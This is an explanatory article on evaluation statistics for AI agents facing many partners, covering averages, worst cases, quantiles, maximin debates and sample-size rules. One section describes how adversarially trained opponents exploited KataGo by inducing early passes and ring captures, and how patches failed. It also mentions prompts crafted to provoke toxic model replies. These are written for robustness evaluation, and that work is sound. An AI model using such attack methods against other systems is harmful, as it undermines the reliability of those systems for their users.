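# Summarizing an AI agent's behavior across different partners: averages, quantiles, tail averages, regret and robust scores

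## What an evaluation with many partners measures

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. When an agent deals with other agents or people, such as when it bargains over a price or drives on a public road, how well it does depends partly on whom it meets. An agent that trusts every offer will do well with honest sellers and badly with the occasional cheat. An evaluator therefore runs the agent with many different partners, records a result for each, and summarizes the results in one number or a few. Two reasonable ways of summarizing them can rank the same agents in different orders.

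The *agent under test* is the AI agent being evaluated. It is fixed, meaning that its training is over, though it may still react to what happens during a game. A *partner* is any other agent or person it interacts with, including one who cheats or sabotages. Researchers also use the terms co-player, teammate and background player. An *episode* is one complete run, such as one game or one negotiation. The *partner score* is the agent's expected result with one given partner, averaged over episodes, and higher is better. The *partner mix* is the probability distribution from which partners come, for example 80% honest sellers and 20% cheats. Evaluators rarely know the mix that a new agent will meet in the world, so they work with an *estimated mix*, which is their best guess.

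Together these make a table, with a partner score for every pairing of an agent and a partner. *The Convention Gap* (2026) contains a real example for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Seven programs played 100 games in each of the 49 ordered pairings. Averaged over all its games, the best program, Piers, scored 13.4 and the worst, Flawed, scored 0.2. Flawed ruined nearly every game it joined, which lowered the other programs' averages too. The published figures imply that Piers would average between 15.5 and 15.9 without its 200 games with Flawed. An average over partners always depends on the mix of partners, and here Flawed was in two thirteenths of Piers's games.

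### The Melting Pot protocol

Several later evaluations borrow their procedure from Melting Pot, a suite of test games for agents that learn by trial, error and reward (reinforcement learning). *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the suite with the example of a carmaker that does not know whether its self-driving cars will be a small minority on the road or soon the majority.

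A Melting Pot test, called a scenario, combines a substrate with a background population. The substrate is the physical game, with its map, objects and rules. The background population supplies partners for the players under test, called focal players. Developers may train their agents on the substrate for as long as they like, but the agents meet the background players only in the test, much as an image classifier is tested on pictures that were not in its training data.

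*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) enlarged the suite to over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios. Two of the scenarios differ only in their background players. Both use a sixteen-player game in which berries ripen faster the more the players agree on one color, and four focal players who prefer red berries join twelve background players. In one scenario the background players plant green and the focal players have to go along with it, while in the other the background players plant red and the focal players do well. Both scenarios are in "visitor" mode because the background players outnumber the focal players. In "resident" mode, most of the players are focal.

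The main score is the focal per-capita return. The evaluators estimate each focal player's expected total reward over an episode, then average these estimates across the focal players. With m focal players whose expected returns are R₁ to Rₘ, the score is (R₁ + … + Rₘ) / m. It excludes the background players' rewards.

Different games use very different scoring scales, so the evaluators next rescale the scores in each scenario to run from 0 to 1. Usually, 0 is the score of an agent that acts at random and 1 is the score of an agent trained directly on that one scenario. The rescaled scores can be misleading. For example, Agapiou and colleagues note that in a game called Coins, the random agent scores so badly that every trained agent looks strong by comparison, although none had learned to cooperate.

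The last step averages over scenarios. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025), which reuses the protocol, takes the plain mean of the agent's scenario scores, so every scenario counts equally, whether its partners are common or rare in the world. The paper also reports the lowest scenario score and the largest regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best attainable one. Each scenario score is already an average over episodes and over the partners that the evaluators sample from the background population, so a single published figure can average over partners, episodes and scenarios. Leibo and colleagues acknowledged that the ranking of agents depends on how much each scenario contributes, and called their averaging "only a simple evaluation which is far from the only option".

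An evaluation also depends on whose returns it counts. An agent can raise its per-capita return at its partners' expense, and the main score does not measure the harm to them. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggested the background players' return as a secondary measure. In their experiments, agents trained on the whole group's reward usually left the background players better off than agents trained on their own reward did, but scored lower themselves on average.

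An agent's score can also reflect its partners' errors. In the NeurIPS 2025 competition covered in *MINDGAMES* (2026), language models played social games against one another, including Mafia, a game of hidden roles. The top two Mafia models forfeited only 4 and 5 games through their own errors, but played in 129 and 131 games in which an opponent made an error. Many models ranked high mainly because they survived games that other agents' errors had spoiled.

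### Averages in evaluations of language-model agents

Evaluations of agents built on large language models still mostly report averages, including when the agents are tested with partners. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the mean task success rate as the dominant measure for AI agents in general.

The evaluation most similar to Melting Pot is the Concordia Contest of 2024, in which agents use written language to haggle over fruit, decide whether to join a strike, or agree on a pub for the evening. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on entries from 25 teams. All entries ran on one small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the level of the scores is now out of date. The contest kept Melting Pot's held-out partners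 and its visitor and resident modes, but its protocol scores a focal agent by the proportion of players in the group who play jointly cooperative strategies, not by the agent's own reward. The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, but results varied widely between scenarios. Agents did rather poorly in most of them and came close to 90% of the theoretical maximum in one. The organizers ranked agents mainly by Elo, the chess rating system, because randomized settings made raw scores hard to compare between scenarios.

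Other evaluations compress their results similarly. *VS-Bench* (2025), which tests models that take images as well as text, combines play in ten games into one overall return, 31.4 for OpenAI's o3 against 62.7 for human participants. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for research on cooperation with unfamiliar teammates, treats all its test teammates as equally likely "per common practice", so its score is a plain mean. It divides each result by an estimate of the best result anyone could get with that teammate, since a low team score may be due to a weak teammate. *CoopEval* (2026) reports more of the underlying results, including the payoffs for each pairing of language models.

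Which agents score well on average depends on the scenarios included. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed a Melting Pot contest whose final test ran agents from 23 teams on 51 held-out scenarios. The top entries were more likely to score high in scenarios that did not require cooperation, and some entries with lower totals had stronger cooperative abilities. The winning team had hard-coded a policy for particular substrates.

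### Partners and episodes

Results in an evaluation with many partners vary for two reasons. The evaluator draws different partners, and the same agent and partner may succeed in one episode and fail in another.

Suppose two agents score 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and both average 0.9. Agent X fails in 10% of its episodes with every partner, while Agent Y always succeeds with 90% of partners and always fails with the other 10%.

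The average over the worst 10% depends on whether the evaluator sorts episodes or partners. If the evaluator sorts episodes, the worst 10% are all failures, so both agents get 0. If the evaluator sorts partners by their partner scores, X gets 0.9, because it has the same score with everyone, and Y gets 0. A person who sees X fail can try again and will probably succeed, but trying again won't help a person in Y's worst 10%.

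The variance of a single episode's result is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for both agents. This is the sum of the variance between partner scores and the average variance among episodes with the same partner. All of X's variance is among episodes with the same partner, while all of Y's is between partner scores.

Rabanser and colleagues draw this distinction for tasks instead of partners. They point out that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. They run each task several times, and one of their measures, outcome consistency, averages (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. If we apply this measure to partners instead of tasks, X scores 0.64 and Y scores 1, because Y's outcome with any given partner is always the same. The measure distinguishes the two agents, but it reflects consistency rather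 than success with every partner, so Y scores higher despite being useless to a tenth of its partners.

The evaluator needs repeated episodes with each partner to see the difference between X and Y. With one episode for each of a thousand partners, both agents fail about 100 times, and the evaluator can't tell them apart from the data. Ten episodes per partner are enough to expose Y, but X will fail more often with some partners by chance, so the worst tenth of its observed partner scores will average about 0.72, though the true figure is 0.9. With 80 episodes per partner, that average rises to about 0.84.

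Published evaluations use different units. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reports the average reward and a coordination failure rate, which is the share of episodes in which the joint reward is at or below a set threshold. The rate is useful because two policies with the same average can differ in how often they fail badly, but it is calculated over episodes regardless of partner, so X and Y would both get 10%. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) puts ten copies of one model together, repeats this five times, and reports the mean with a 95% confidence interval. The interval reflects variation between runs but not between kinds of partner, since each model was paired only with copies of itself.

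Using a smaller unit, such as a single card play, can also give a bad partner very little weight. In the Hanabi games of *The Convention Gap*, each pairing with Flawed as the partner produced between 24 and 105 card plays, because those games ended early. Pairings of two different programs that didn't include Flawed produced between 382 and 2,464. Pooling the plays would therefore give the worst partner the least weight. "The worst 10%" is ambiguous unless the evaluator states the unit, such as plays, games or partners.

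### A running example

The following table uses invented numbers. Three agents, Open, Guarded and Closed, face a mix of five types of partner. Cooperative partners help whoever they meet, reciprocal ones return the treatment they get, and erratic ones are hard to predict. Exploitative partners take advantage of trust, and the saboteur tries to make the agent fail. Each entry is a partner score, which is an average over episodes. The example treats all partners of one type as alike. The last column gives the highest score any policy could reach with that type.

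| Partner type | Share of the mix | Open | Guarded | Closed | Best attainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 60% | 9 | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Reciprocal | 25% | 9 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Erratic | 10% | 6 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Exploitative | 4% | 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Saboteur | 1% | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The *average* multiplies each partner score by that partner's share of the mix and adds up the products. For Open this gives 0.60 × 9 + 0.25 × 9 + 0.10 × 6 + 0.04 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 8.29. The average is 7.00 for Guarded and 4.97 for Closed. Weighting the five types equally, as Melting Pot does with its scenarios, would give 5.0 for Open, 5.2 for Guarded and 4.4 for Closed.

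The *minimum*, or worst case, is the lowest partner score in an agent's column. The shares affect it only by determining which partners are in the mix. The minimum is 0 for Open and Guarded and 2 for Closed, in each case with the saboteur.

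## The average and the minimum

In the running example, Open's results will average 8.29 over a long series of encounters if partners keep arriving in the estimated proportions. High scores with some partners make up for low scores with others, so an agent can have this average and still score 1 with exploitative partners. Closed's minimum of 2, by contrast, means that its expected result is at least 2 with every partner type in the table.

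Villin and colleagues also show that, for a fixed set of partners, the lowest average over all possible mixes equals the minimum. A weighted average cannot fall below the smallest number in it, and it equals that number when the mix contains only the worst partner. Closed will therefore average at least 2 whatever the shares are, as long as no new types appear. Open's average of 8.29 depends on one particular set of shares, and across all mixes Open is guaranteed only 0.

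### Weights and duplicates

Open scores 2 points more than Guarded with cooperative partners, 1 point more with reciprocal ones and 4 points less with exploitative ones. The two agents score the same with the other two types. If c, r and e are the shares of cooperative, reciprocal and exploitative partners, Open has the higher average when 2c + r is greater than 4e. In the estimated mix, 2c + r is 1.45 and 4e is 0.16, so Open is well ahead. With equal weight on all five types, 2c + r is 0.6 and 4e is 0.8, so Guarded leads.

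An evaluator who weights all partners equally can unintentionally reverse this result by adding partners, even though the agents' behavior stays the same. Suppose the evaluator trains two more partners and both turn out to behave just like the cooperative one. Three of the seven partners are now cooperative, and Open leads again by 6.14 to 5.71. Adding just one of them would also have put Open ahead. If both new partners had been exploitative instead, Open would have come last.

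| Summary | Open | Guarded | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, estimated mix | 8.29 | 7.00 | 4.97 |
| Average, five types equally weighted | 5.00 | 5.20 | 4.40 |
| Average, two more cooperative partners | 6.14 | 5.71 | 4.57 |
| Average, two more exploitative partners | 3.86 | 5.14 | 4.57 |
| Minimum, all five types | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Minimum, without the saboteur | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Weighting partners by their estimated shares solves the problem of duplicates, because three copies of the cooperative partner then split the 60%. The estimate doesn't always need to be precise. If the other types keep their relative proportions, Guarded has a higher average than Open only when exploitative partners make up more than 27% of the mix, so an evaluator who is unsure whether the true figure is 2% or 10% can still tell that Open's average is higher. Without any estimate, the evaluator can group similar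 partners and weight the groups equally, but must then decide which partners count as similar.

The minimum depends on which partners are in the set, not on how many times each appears. Open's minimum is 0 whether the set has one cooperative partner or three hundred. Removing the saboteur, who makes up 1% of the mix, raises Guarded's minimum from 0 to 5 and moves Guarded from last (tied with Open) to first (tied with Closed).

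### Hopeless partners

Some partners can ruin the result whatever the agent does. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare soup and score only when they deliver it. A partner who stands at the delivery spot prevents any delivery. If the set includes this partner, every agent has a minimum score of 0, so the minimum can't be used to distinguish a good agent from a useless one.

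Villin and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that in every scenario, at least two policies achieve different scores. They consider this realistic for cooperative tasks. But the assumption only excludes scenarios where every policy gets the same score. The saboteur in the running example satisfies it, since Closed scores 2 and Open scores 0, yet no policy can score more than 2 with it. No agent's minimum can therefore exceed 2, even if the agent gets the best attainable score with every other partner.

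A minimum of 0 can also come from a real weakness in the agent. On the Melting Pot version of the cooking game, Villin and colleagues list a minimum of 0 both for an agent that acts at random and for a trained agent from an earlier study, although their averages are about 61 and 82. The earlier study's setting was slightly different. One of the new agents scored about 225 in its worst scenario, so it was possible to score well above 0 with every partner. An evaluator could not have learned this from a minimum of 0 alone and would also need an estimate of the best attainable score.

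Knott and colleagues instead wrote a set of tests for Overcooked in which the right behavior is obvious to a human. In one, the partner stops moving and the agent should take over its work. In another, the partner insists on delivering the soup it is holding, and the agent should get out of its way. To check that the tests were reasonable, they ran a hand-designed planning program, which scored 95% on the tests that involve handling different partners but don't require memory. None of the agents trained with deep reinforcement learning scored above 65% on the full set, a weakness that was barely visible in their average reward. Starting training games from more varied positions raised the test scores but lowered the average reward.

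### Missing partners and noise

An evaluator usually has only a sample of partners, and the worst partner in the sample may be much better than the worst in the population. If the evaluator draws 50 partners at random from the estimated mix, the probability of drawing no saboteur is 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.605. Guarded's observed minimum would be 5 or more in about 60% of such evaluations and 0 in the other 40%, even if the evaluator measured every score perfectly. The evaluator would need several hundred draws to be unlikely to miss the saboteurs.

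Adding a partner can lower the observed minimum but never raise it. An agent that faced 500 partners will therefore tend to have a lower minimum than an equally good agent that faced 50. The expected value of the sample average is the same with 50 partners as with 500.

Sampling almost always misses rarer types. Knott and colleagues argue that human behavior has a long tail of unusual cases that no reasonable sample would include but that will come up once there are enough users. Suppose one partner in 100,000 is of some harmful type. An evaluation with 1,000 random partners has a 99% chance of missing that type, but an agent that later has ten million encounters will meet it about 100 times. A failure this rare also hardly changes the average.

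If the missing partners resemble the ones in the test, the evaluator can limit how far the agent's scores with them could be from its test scores, using a bound from Villin and colleagues. They compare two partners by adding up the differences between their action probabilities at the point in the game where the total is largest. If the total is below ε, the agent's scores with the two partners differ by less than ε × T² × r / 2, where T is the number of rounds and r is the largest reward in a round.

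The bound can be very loose. The same paper includes an experiment with three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a player who cooperates with a defector gets 0 and two defectors get 1 each. The largest reward is 5 and ε is 0.5, so the bound is 11.25, while the agent's total can only range from 0 to 15. An agent acting at random had a minimum of 1.50 with the nine original partners and 2.18 with 512 random variants of them, a difference of only 0.68. The minimum was higher with the variants because one original partner always defects, while its variants sometimes cooperate.

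Noise has the opposite effect and lowers the observed minimum. Suppose the agent's true score is 0.70 with each of 50 identical partners. The evaluator estimates each score with a standard error of 0.05, which takes 84 episodes per partner if every episode is a success or a failure. Some partners will look bad by chance alone, as with Agent X in the previous section. If the errors are normally distributed, the expected minimum is about 0.59, and with 500 identical partners it would be about 0.55. The average of the 50 estimates has a standard error of only 0.007.

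Running four times as many episodes would raise the expected minimum only from 0.59 to 0.64. A remedy that needs fewer episodes is to run the agent again with the partner that scored lowest and report only the score from the new episodes. In the example, this second score would average 0.70. This corrects the error that comes from picking the lowest estimate, but the evaluator may have picked the wrong partner, and the score still doesn't cover partner types that were never in the sample.

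### A worst case found by search

An evaluator can search for a bad partner instead of waiting for one to turn up in a sample. The best-known example is *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), in which Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it uses a neural network to search possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how far it searches. The attackers could feed any position to KataGo's network and see its output, but could not look inside the network. Their own network began with random settings and learned only from its own moves in games against frozen copies of KataGo. It played early, weaker versions first and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network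 to predict KataGo's replies.

The first successful opponent got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without look-ahead, and its training used 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a rule that prevented this mistake and searched for another opponent. The second opponent got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 1,007 of 1,052 games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. They estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at this setting. The second opponent still won 72% of games against the unpatched version at ten million visits. Its training used less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

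This opponent was bad at Go and lost to human amateurs, so an evaluator who tested KataGo only against strong players would have left it out. Human experts learned its strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

A search like this gives an upper limit on the agent's minimum. Since KataGo won about 4% of its games against the ring-capturing opponent, its minimum at that setting is about 4% or lower. Nobody can calculate the exact figure, because Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions. If a search finds no opponent that beats the agent, the agent might be robust or the search might have been too weak.

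Attempts to repair KataGo illustrate the second possibility. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested three defenses. KataGo's developer had already added positions from the ring attack to its training, and the defended program never lost to the original attacker. When the researchers trained that attacker further against the defended program, its win rate rose from 0% to 92%, with 8% of the computation used for the defense. An evaluator who had tested only the original attacker would have wrongly concluded that the weakness was gone. Another attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 KataGo network playing at 65,536 visits.

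The second defense was a nine-round arms race in which the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against the result. The final KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against, but the next attacker still won 42% at 65,536 visits. A separately trained attacker won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defense gave some protection. The third defense used a different type of neural network, but that program also lost to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play training, in which a program only faces an opponent that plays as it does.

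KataGo plays extremely well against ordinary opponents. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), many experts had predicted that even one win would count as a success, and Shin said afterwards that he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with that head start. The ring-capturing opponent needed no head start. If one opponent in 10,000 used its strategy, KataGo's average win rate would fall by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

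### Wald, Rawls and Harsanyi

Statisticians and philosophers have long disagreed over versions of the question of how much such a rare opponent should count. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), the statistician Abraham Wald treated decisions under uncertainty as a game against Nature. His rule selects the option whose largest expected loss is smallest. In terms of scores, this is the option with the highest minimum, so the rule is also called maximin. Wald recommended it when the probabilities don't exist or the decision-maker doesn't know them. He admitted that Nature can hardly want to hurt anyone, but thought it reasonable to act as if it did when its choice is unknown.

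John Rawls used a similar idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. He argued that people would agree to this if they had to choose the rules of their society without knowing their own position in it. He defended maximin for choices under uncertainty only when three conditions hold together: the probabilities are very unreliable, the chooser cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the alternatives have outcomes the chooser could hardly accept.

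The running example meets these conditions only under special assumptions. Maximin selects Closed, which scores 4 points lower than Open with 85% of partners and 1 point lower with another 10%. Closed scores 4 points higher with exploitative partners and 2 points higher with the saboteur. Choosing Closed makes sense if the estimated mix is worthless, if scores above 2 are of little use and if a score of 0 is a disaster. If a score of 9 is much more valuable than a score of 5, the second condition fails.

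The economist John Harsanyi attacked maximin in a 1975 article, *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* He imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job requires a flight that might crash, so maximin selects the dull job, however small the risk. Harsanyi thought it irrational to let a very unlikely outcome decide everything. He pointed out that maximin amounts to giving the worst outcome a probability of one, or nearly one. For partner mixes the probability is exactly one, since the mix that produces the minimum consists only of the worst partner. In the running example, Closed would have the highest minimum even if only one partner in a billion were a saboteur.

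Another of Harsanyi's examples resembles the problem of the hopeless partner. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough medicine for one. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months of life. Harsanyi argued that the difference principle would give the medicine to the cancer patient, who is worse off, even though the other patient would benefit far more. He preferred to maximize average utility, assuming an equal chance of being anyone in the society.

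Rawls had answered some of these points in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974). He distinguished a rule for choosing under uncertainty from a principle of fairness between people, and said that the difference principle applies to the basic institutions of a society and not to small cases such as a doctor with two patients. Harsanyi replied that basic moral principles should not change with the size of the case. Rawls also rejected assigning an equal chance to each position in society, because people who know nothing about their position have no grounds for doing so.

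Rawls's fairness argument applies only partly to AI agents. He objected to average utility because it lets gains for some people make up for losses to others. A partner score usually measures the agent's own result, and a low score with the saboteur harms nobody who has a claim to better treatment. The argument does apply when the score also measures how well a user fares. If a negotiating agent serves one customer badly, its good results with other customers don't help that customer.

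Harsanyi's objection depends on the unlikely outcome staying unlikely. A passenger's better job doesn't make a plane more likely to crash, but people can choose how to behave toward an AI agent. Knott and colleagues note that deploying an agent changes the behavior it meets. Tseng and colleagues report that online players went on to find new versions of the ring attack on KataGo by themselves. An estimate of the mix of opponents made before the attack became known would have given players who used it a share of almost zero, and that estimate was out of date as soon as other players learned how to win.

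## Lower quantiles

Harsanyi objected to letting one very unlikely outcome decide everything. An evaluator who agrees, but doesn't want good results with most partners to hide bad ones, can report a lower quantile. The evaluator chooses a tail level, alpha, such as 10%, and adds up the partners' shares of the mix, starting with the worst partner score, until the total is at least alpha. The score of the last partner added is the lower quantile. Formally, it is the smallest score x such that at least a share alpha of the mix yields x or less. Bankers call the same quantity value at risk.

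If the alpha-quantile of an agent's scores is x, the agent scores below x with at most a share alpha of its partners. For example, if the 10% quantile is 6, the agent scores below 6 with at most one partner in ten.

A quantile is usually steadier than the minimum, which tends to fall as the evaluator adds partners. For the same reason, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses roughly the 98th percentile, rather than the best result on record, to estimate the performance developers can expect from a language model trained with a given amount of computation.

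### Depth and jumps

In the running example, Open scores 0 with the saboteur, 1 with exploitative partners and 6 with erratic ones. Counting from the lowest score up, the cumulative share of the mix is 1% after the saboteur, 5% after the exploitative partners and 15% after the erratic ones. The count reaches 10% among the erratic partners, so Open's 10% quantile is 6. The same procedure gives the other entries.

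| Tail level | Open | Guarded | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5% | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 20% | 9 | 7 | 5 |

Open and Guarded both have a 10% quantile of 6, although Open scores 1 with exploitative partners and Guarded scores 5. The quantile depends on the number of partners with whom an agent scores below 6, but not on how far below 6 those scores are. If Open lost a million points with every exploitative partner, its 10% quantile would still be 6.

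At 5%, Open's quantile drops to 1. No partner type gives Open a score between 1 and 6, so the quantile jumps to 6 as soon as the tail level rises above 5%. A small change in the estimated mix has the same effect. If the evaluator had put the share of exploitative partners at 3.9% and given the remaining 0.1% to cooperative ones, Open's 5% quantile would have been 6.

*Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) points out that more data doesn't help when the tail level falls exactly on a jump. If the evaluator samples 1,000 partners from the mix, Open's observed 5% quantile will be 1 about half the time and 6 the other half, and the same is true with 100,000 partners. Bounds on the average of the worst scores still converge in such cases.

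Each agent ranks first or ties for first at some level in the table, so an evaluator who chooses the level after seeing the scores can choose the winner. The evaluator should therefore fix the level in advance, preferably not at a point where a tiny change in the shares would move the result from 1 to 6.

### Faults that add up

Good quantiles on two separate tasks don't guarantee a good quantile for the combined result. Suppose an agent bargains over a price and then arranges the delivery, and scores 1 for each task it does properly and 0 otherwise. It reveals the highest price it would pay to 4% of partners and, independently, books the wrong date with 4%. The 5% quantile is therefore 1 on each task. But the agent does both tasks properly with only 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16% of partners. The other 7.84% meet at least one fault, and because that is more than 5%, the 5% quantile of the total score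 is 1, although the two separate quantiles add up to 2.

The share of partners affected by at least one fault would be 4% if both faults affected the same partners, and 8% if they never affected the same one. With ten independent faults of 4% each, it would be 34%. The average of the combined score always equals the sum of the separate averages (here 0.96 + 0.96 = 1.92). Theorists call a risk measure "coherent" only if it never makes a combined risk look worse than the sum of its parts.

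The remedy is to count a partner as a pass only if the agent does everything properly with it. Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis*, recommend this for computer models of industrial devices such as nuclear reactors. In one of their examples, a simulated device has two outputs that must both stay within limits, and each went outside its limits once in 100 runs. With 95% confidence, each output alone stays within its limits at least 95.3% of the time, which is enough to pass a test that allows violations in 5% of runs. But the two violations occurred in different runs, so the lower bound for both outputs staying within limits in the same run is only 93.8%.

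### How many partners a test needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to show that an agent scores below a pass mark with fewer than 5% of partners, so that its 5% quantile is at least the pass mark. The evaluator draws n partners independently from the mix that the agent will meet in use, and the agent passes with all of them. If the agent fails with a share p of the mix, the probability that it passes is 1 − p for each draw and (1 − p)ⁿ for all n draws, which decreases as p increases.

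The evaluator therefore chooses n so that (1 − p)ⁿ is at most a small number d. An agent that fails with a share p or more of partners then passes the whole test with probability at most d. After n passes, statisticians say that the failing share is below p with confidence 1 − d.

For p = 5% and d = 5%, the evaluator needs at least 59 partners, since 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048. For p = 1%, the evaluator needs 299. At 95% confidence, the number needed is close to 3 divided by p, so ruling out a failing share of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 partners. The rule goes back to the statistician Samuel Wilks in 1941, and nuclear engineers have used it since the early 1990s.

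An agent can get a perfect result in such a test and still have bad partners, since a sample of 59 can easily miss a type as rare as the saboteur. Pál and Makai illustrate this with an imaginary device that has 2,500 possible states, 25 of them unsafe. They checked 59 random states, repeated this 100 times, and found no unsafe state in 55 of the repetitions. In those 55 cases, an analyst could correctly have concluded that fewer than 5% of the states were unsafe, but not that none were. With 458 random states, only one repetition in 100 found no unsafe state.

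The 59-partner test can also reject good agents. An agent that fails with 2% of partners is well within the 5% limit, but has only a 30% chance of succeeding with all 59. The evaluator can allow a few failures if the sample is larger. Each test in the following table gives 95% confidence that the failing share is below 5%.

| Failures allowed | Partners needed | Chance that an agent with a 2% failing share passes |
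|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% |

The evaluator has to choose a row before the test begins. If the evaluator instead tries 59 partners, sees one failure, and only then decides to continue to 93, the agent can pass with either no failures in 59 partners or one in 93. For an agent with a failing share of exactly 5%, this raises the chance of passing from under 5% to 7.5%.

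Pérot, Le Cocguen and colleagues (2019), in *Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization*, used a version that allows for one outlier. They needed an upper limit on the hydrogen that 2,714 drums of nuclear waste gave off, and measuring one drum took over a month. With 38 drums measured, the second-highest measurement is an upper limit for at least 90% of all drums, with 90% confidence. The second-highest was 8.3 liters a year, below the target of 10, while the highest was about 14.

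### When the premises fail

The calculation assumes that the evaluator draws partners independently. Sixty partners made from ten language models with six prompts each may behave like only ten partners, and ten passes support the 5% claim with just 40% confidence. Repeated episodes with the same partner don't count as new draws. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), which limits the average loss of agents that use software tools, similarly treats a complete run of the agent as one observation because the steps within a run depend on one another.

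The partners must also come from the mix that the agent will meet in use. The drum sample may not have met this condition, because 15 of the 38 drums were ones that had already been measured. Pérot and colleagues checked that the sample resembled the whole population in four properties that experts considered important, but this is weaker evidence that the sample is representative than a random draw would be.

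In *Prompt Risk Control* (2023), Zollo, Morrill and colleagues tested what happens when the mix changes. They calculated an upper limit on the median toxicity of a language model's replies from ordinary user queries, then applied it to queries that people had written to provoke harmful replies. The actual median was 0.00083, slightly above the limit of 0.00078, so the guarantee failed. A corrected limit of 0.0154 held, but it was almost 19 times the actual median. The correction also required tens of thousands of examples of the new queries, so an evaluator can't use it for partners that nobody has met yet.

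Finally, the calculation assumes the evaluator measures every partner score without error. If noise gives each failing score a 20% chance of looking acceptable, an agent that fails with 5% of partners passes the 59-partner test 9% of the time, almost twice as often as it would without noise.

Some evaluators try to avoid the large samples by extrapolating. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines a method in which the evaluator gives every test input a risk score, such as the probability of a harmful reply. The evaluator plots the highest scores against the logarithm of their rarity, fits a straight line and extends it to rarer inputs. The line can be far too low if the model in use meets a rare kind of input that the test lacked. On real prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the highest risk for all eleven language models tested. Schwarzer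 and Niekum propose training the models so that the forecast becomes accurate. In a simple game in which an agent must avoid rare traps, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14.

### Order-statistic bounds and quantile risk control

A pass mark turns each score into a pass or a failure. An evaluator who has no pass mark in mind can calculate a lower limit for the quantile directly from the sorted scores, which statisticians call order statistics. The k-th lowest of n scores is at or below the true quantile whenever at least k of the n partners have scores at or below that quantile. Each partner has a probability of at least alpha of being one of them. The evaluator therefore takes the largest k for which

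Σ C(n, j) αʲ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ ≥ 1 − d, summed from j = k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j partners out of n.

For the 10% quantile with 100 partners and 95% confidence, k is 5, so the limit is the fifth-lowest score. This gives nearly 98% confidence, while the sixth-lowest score would give only 94%. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) criticizes the method because k must be a whole number, which often makes the limit lower than necessary. For Open, whose true 10% quantile is 6, the limit from 100 partners would be 1 or less in 56% of evaluations. With 1,000 partners, k is about 85 and the limit is almost always 6. The 59-partner rule is the special case in which k is 1 and the limit is the lowest score.

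This bound covers one tail level. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that covers many levels at once. The paper describes it for losses, where higher is worse, but it works for scores if the direction is reversed. The evaluator sorts the scores and calculates, for each one, an upper limit on the share of the whole population that scores lower. The limits are loose enough that all of them hold at once with 95% probability. Together they form a step function that gives a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the whole distribution. It assumes that any share of the population below the lowest observed score has the worst possible score. The evaluator can then use any lower quantile of this function as a valid lower limit on the true one.

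With such a staircase, the evaluator can change the tail level within some range after seeing the data and still have a valid limit. Snell and colleagues suggest this would help when an outside auditor changes the reporting requirements. However, an evaluator can still choose the level at which a favored agent wins. The flexibility also makes the limits slightly looser. In an experiment on labeling objects in images, the order-statistic method guaranteed a loss of at most 0.166 at a single quantile and the staircase guaranteed at most 0.179, while the actual loss was about 0.13.

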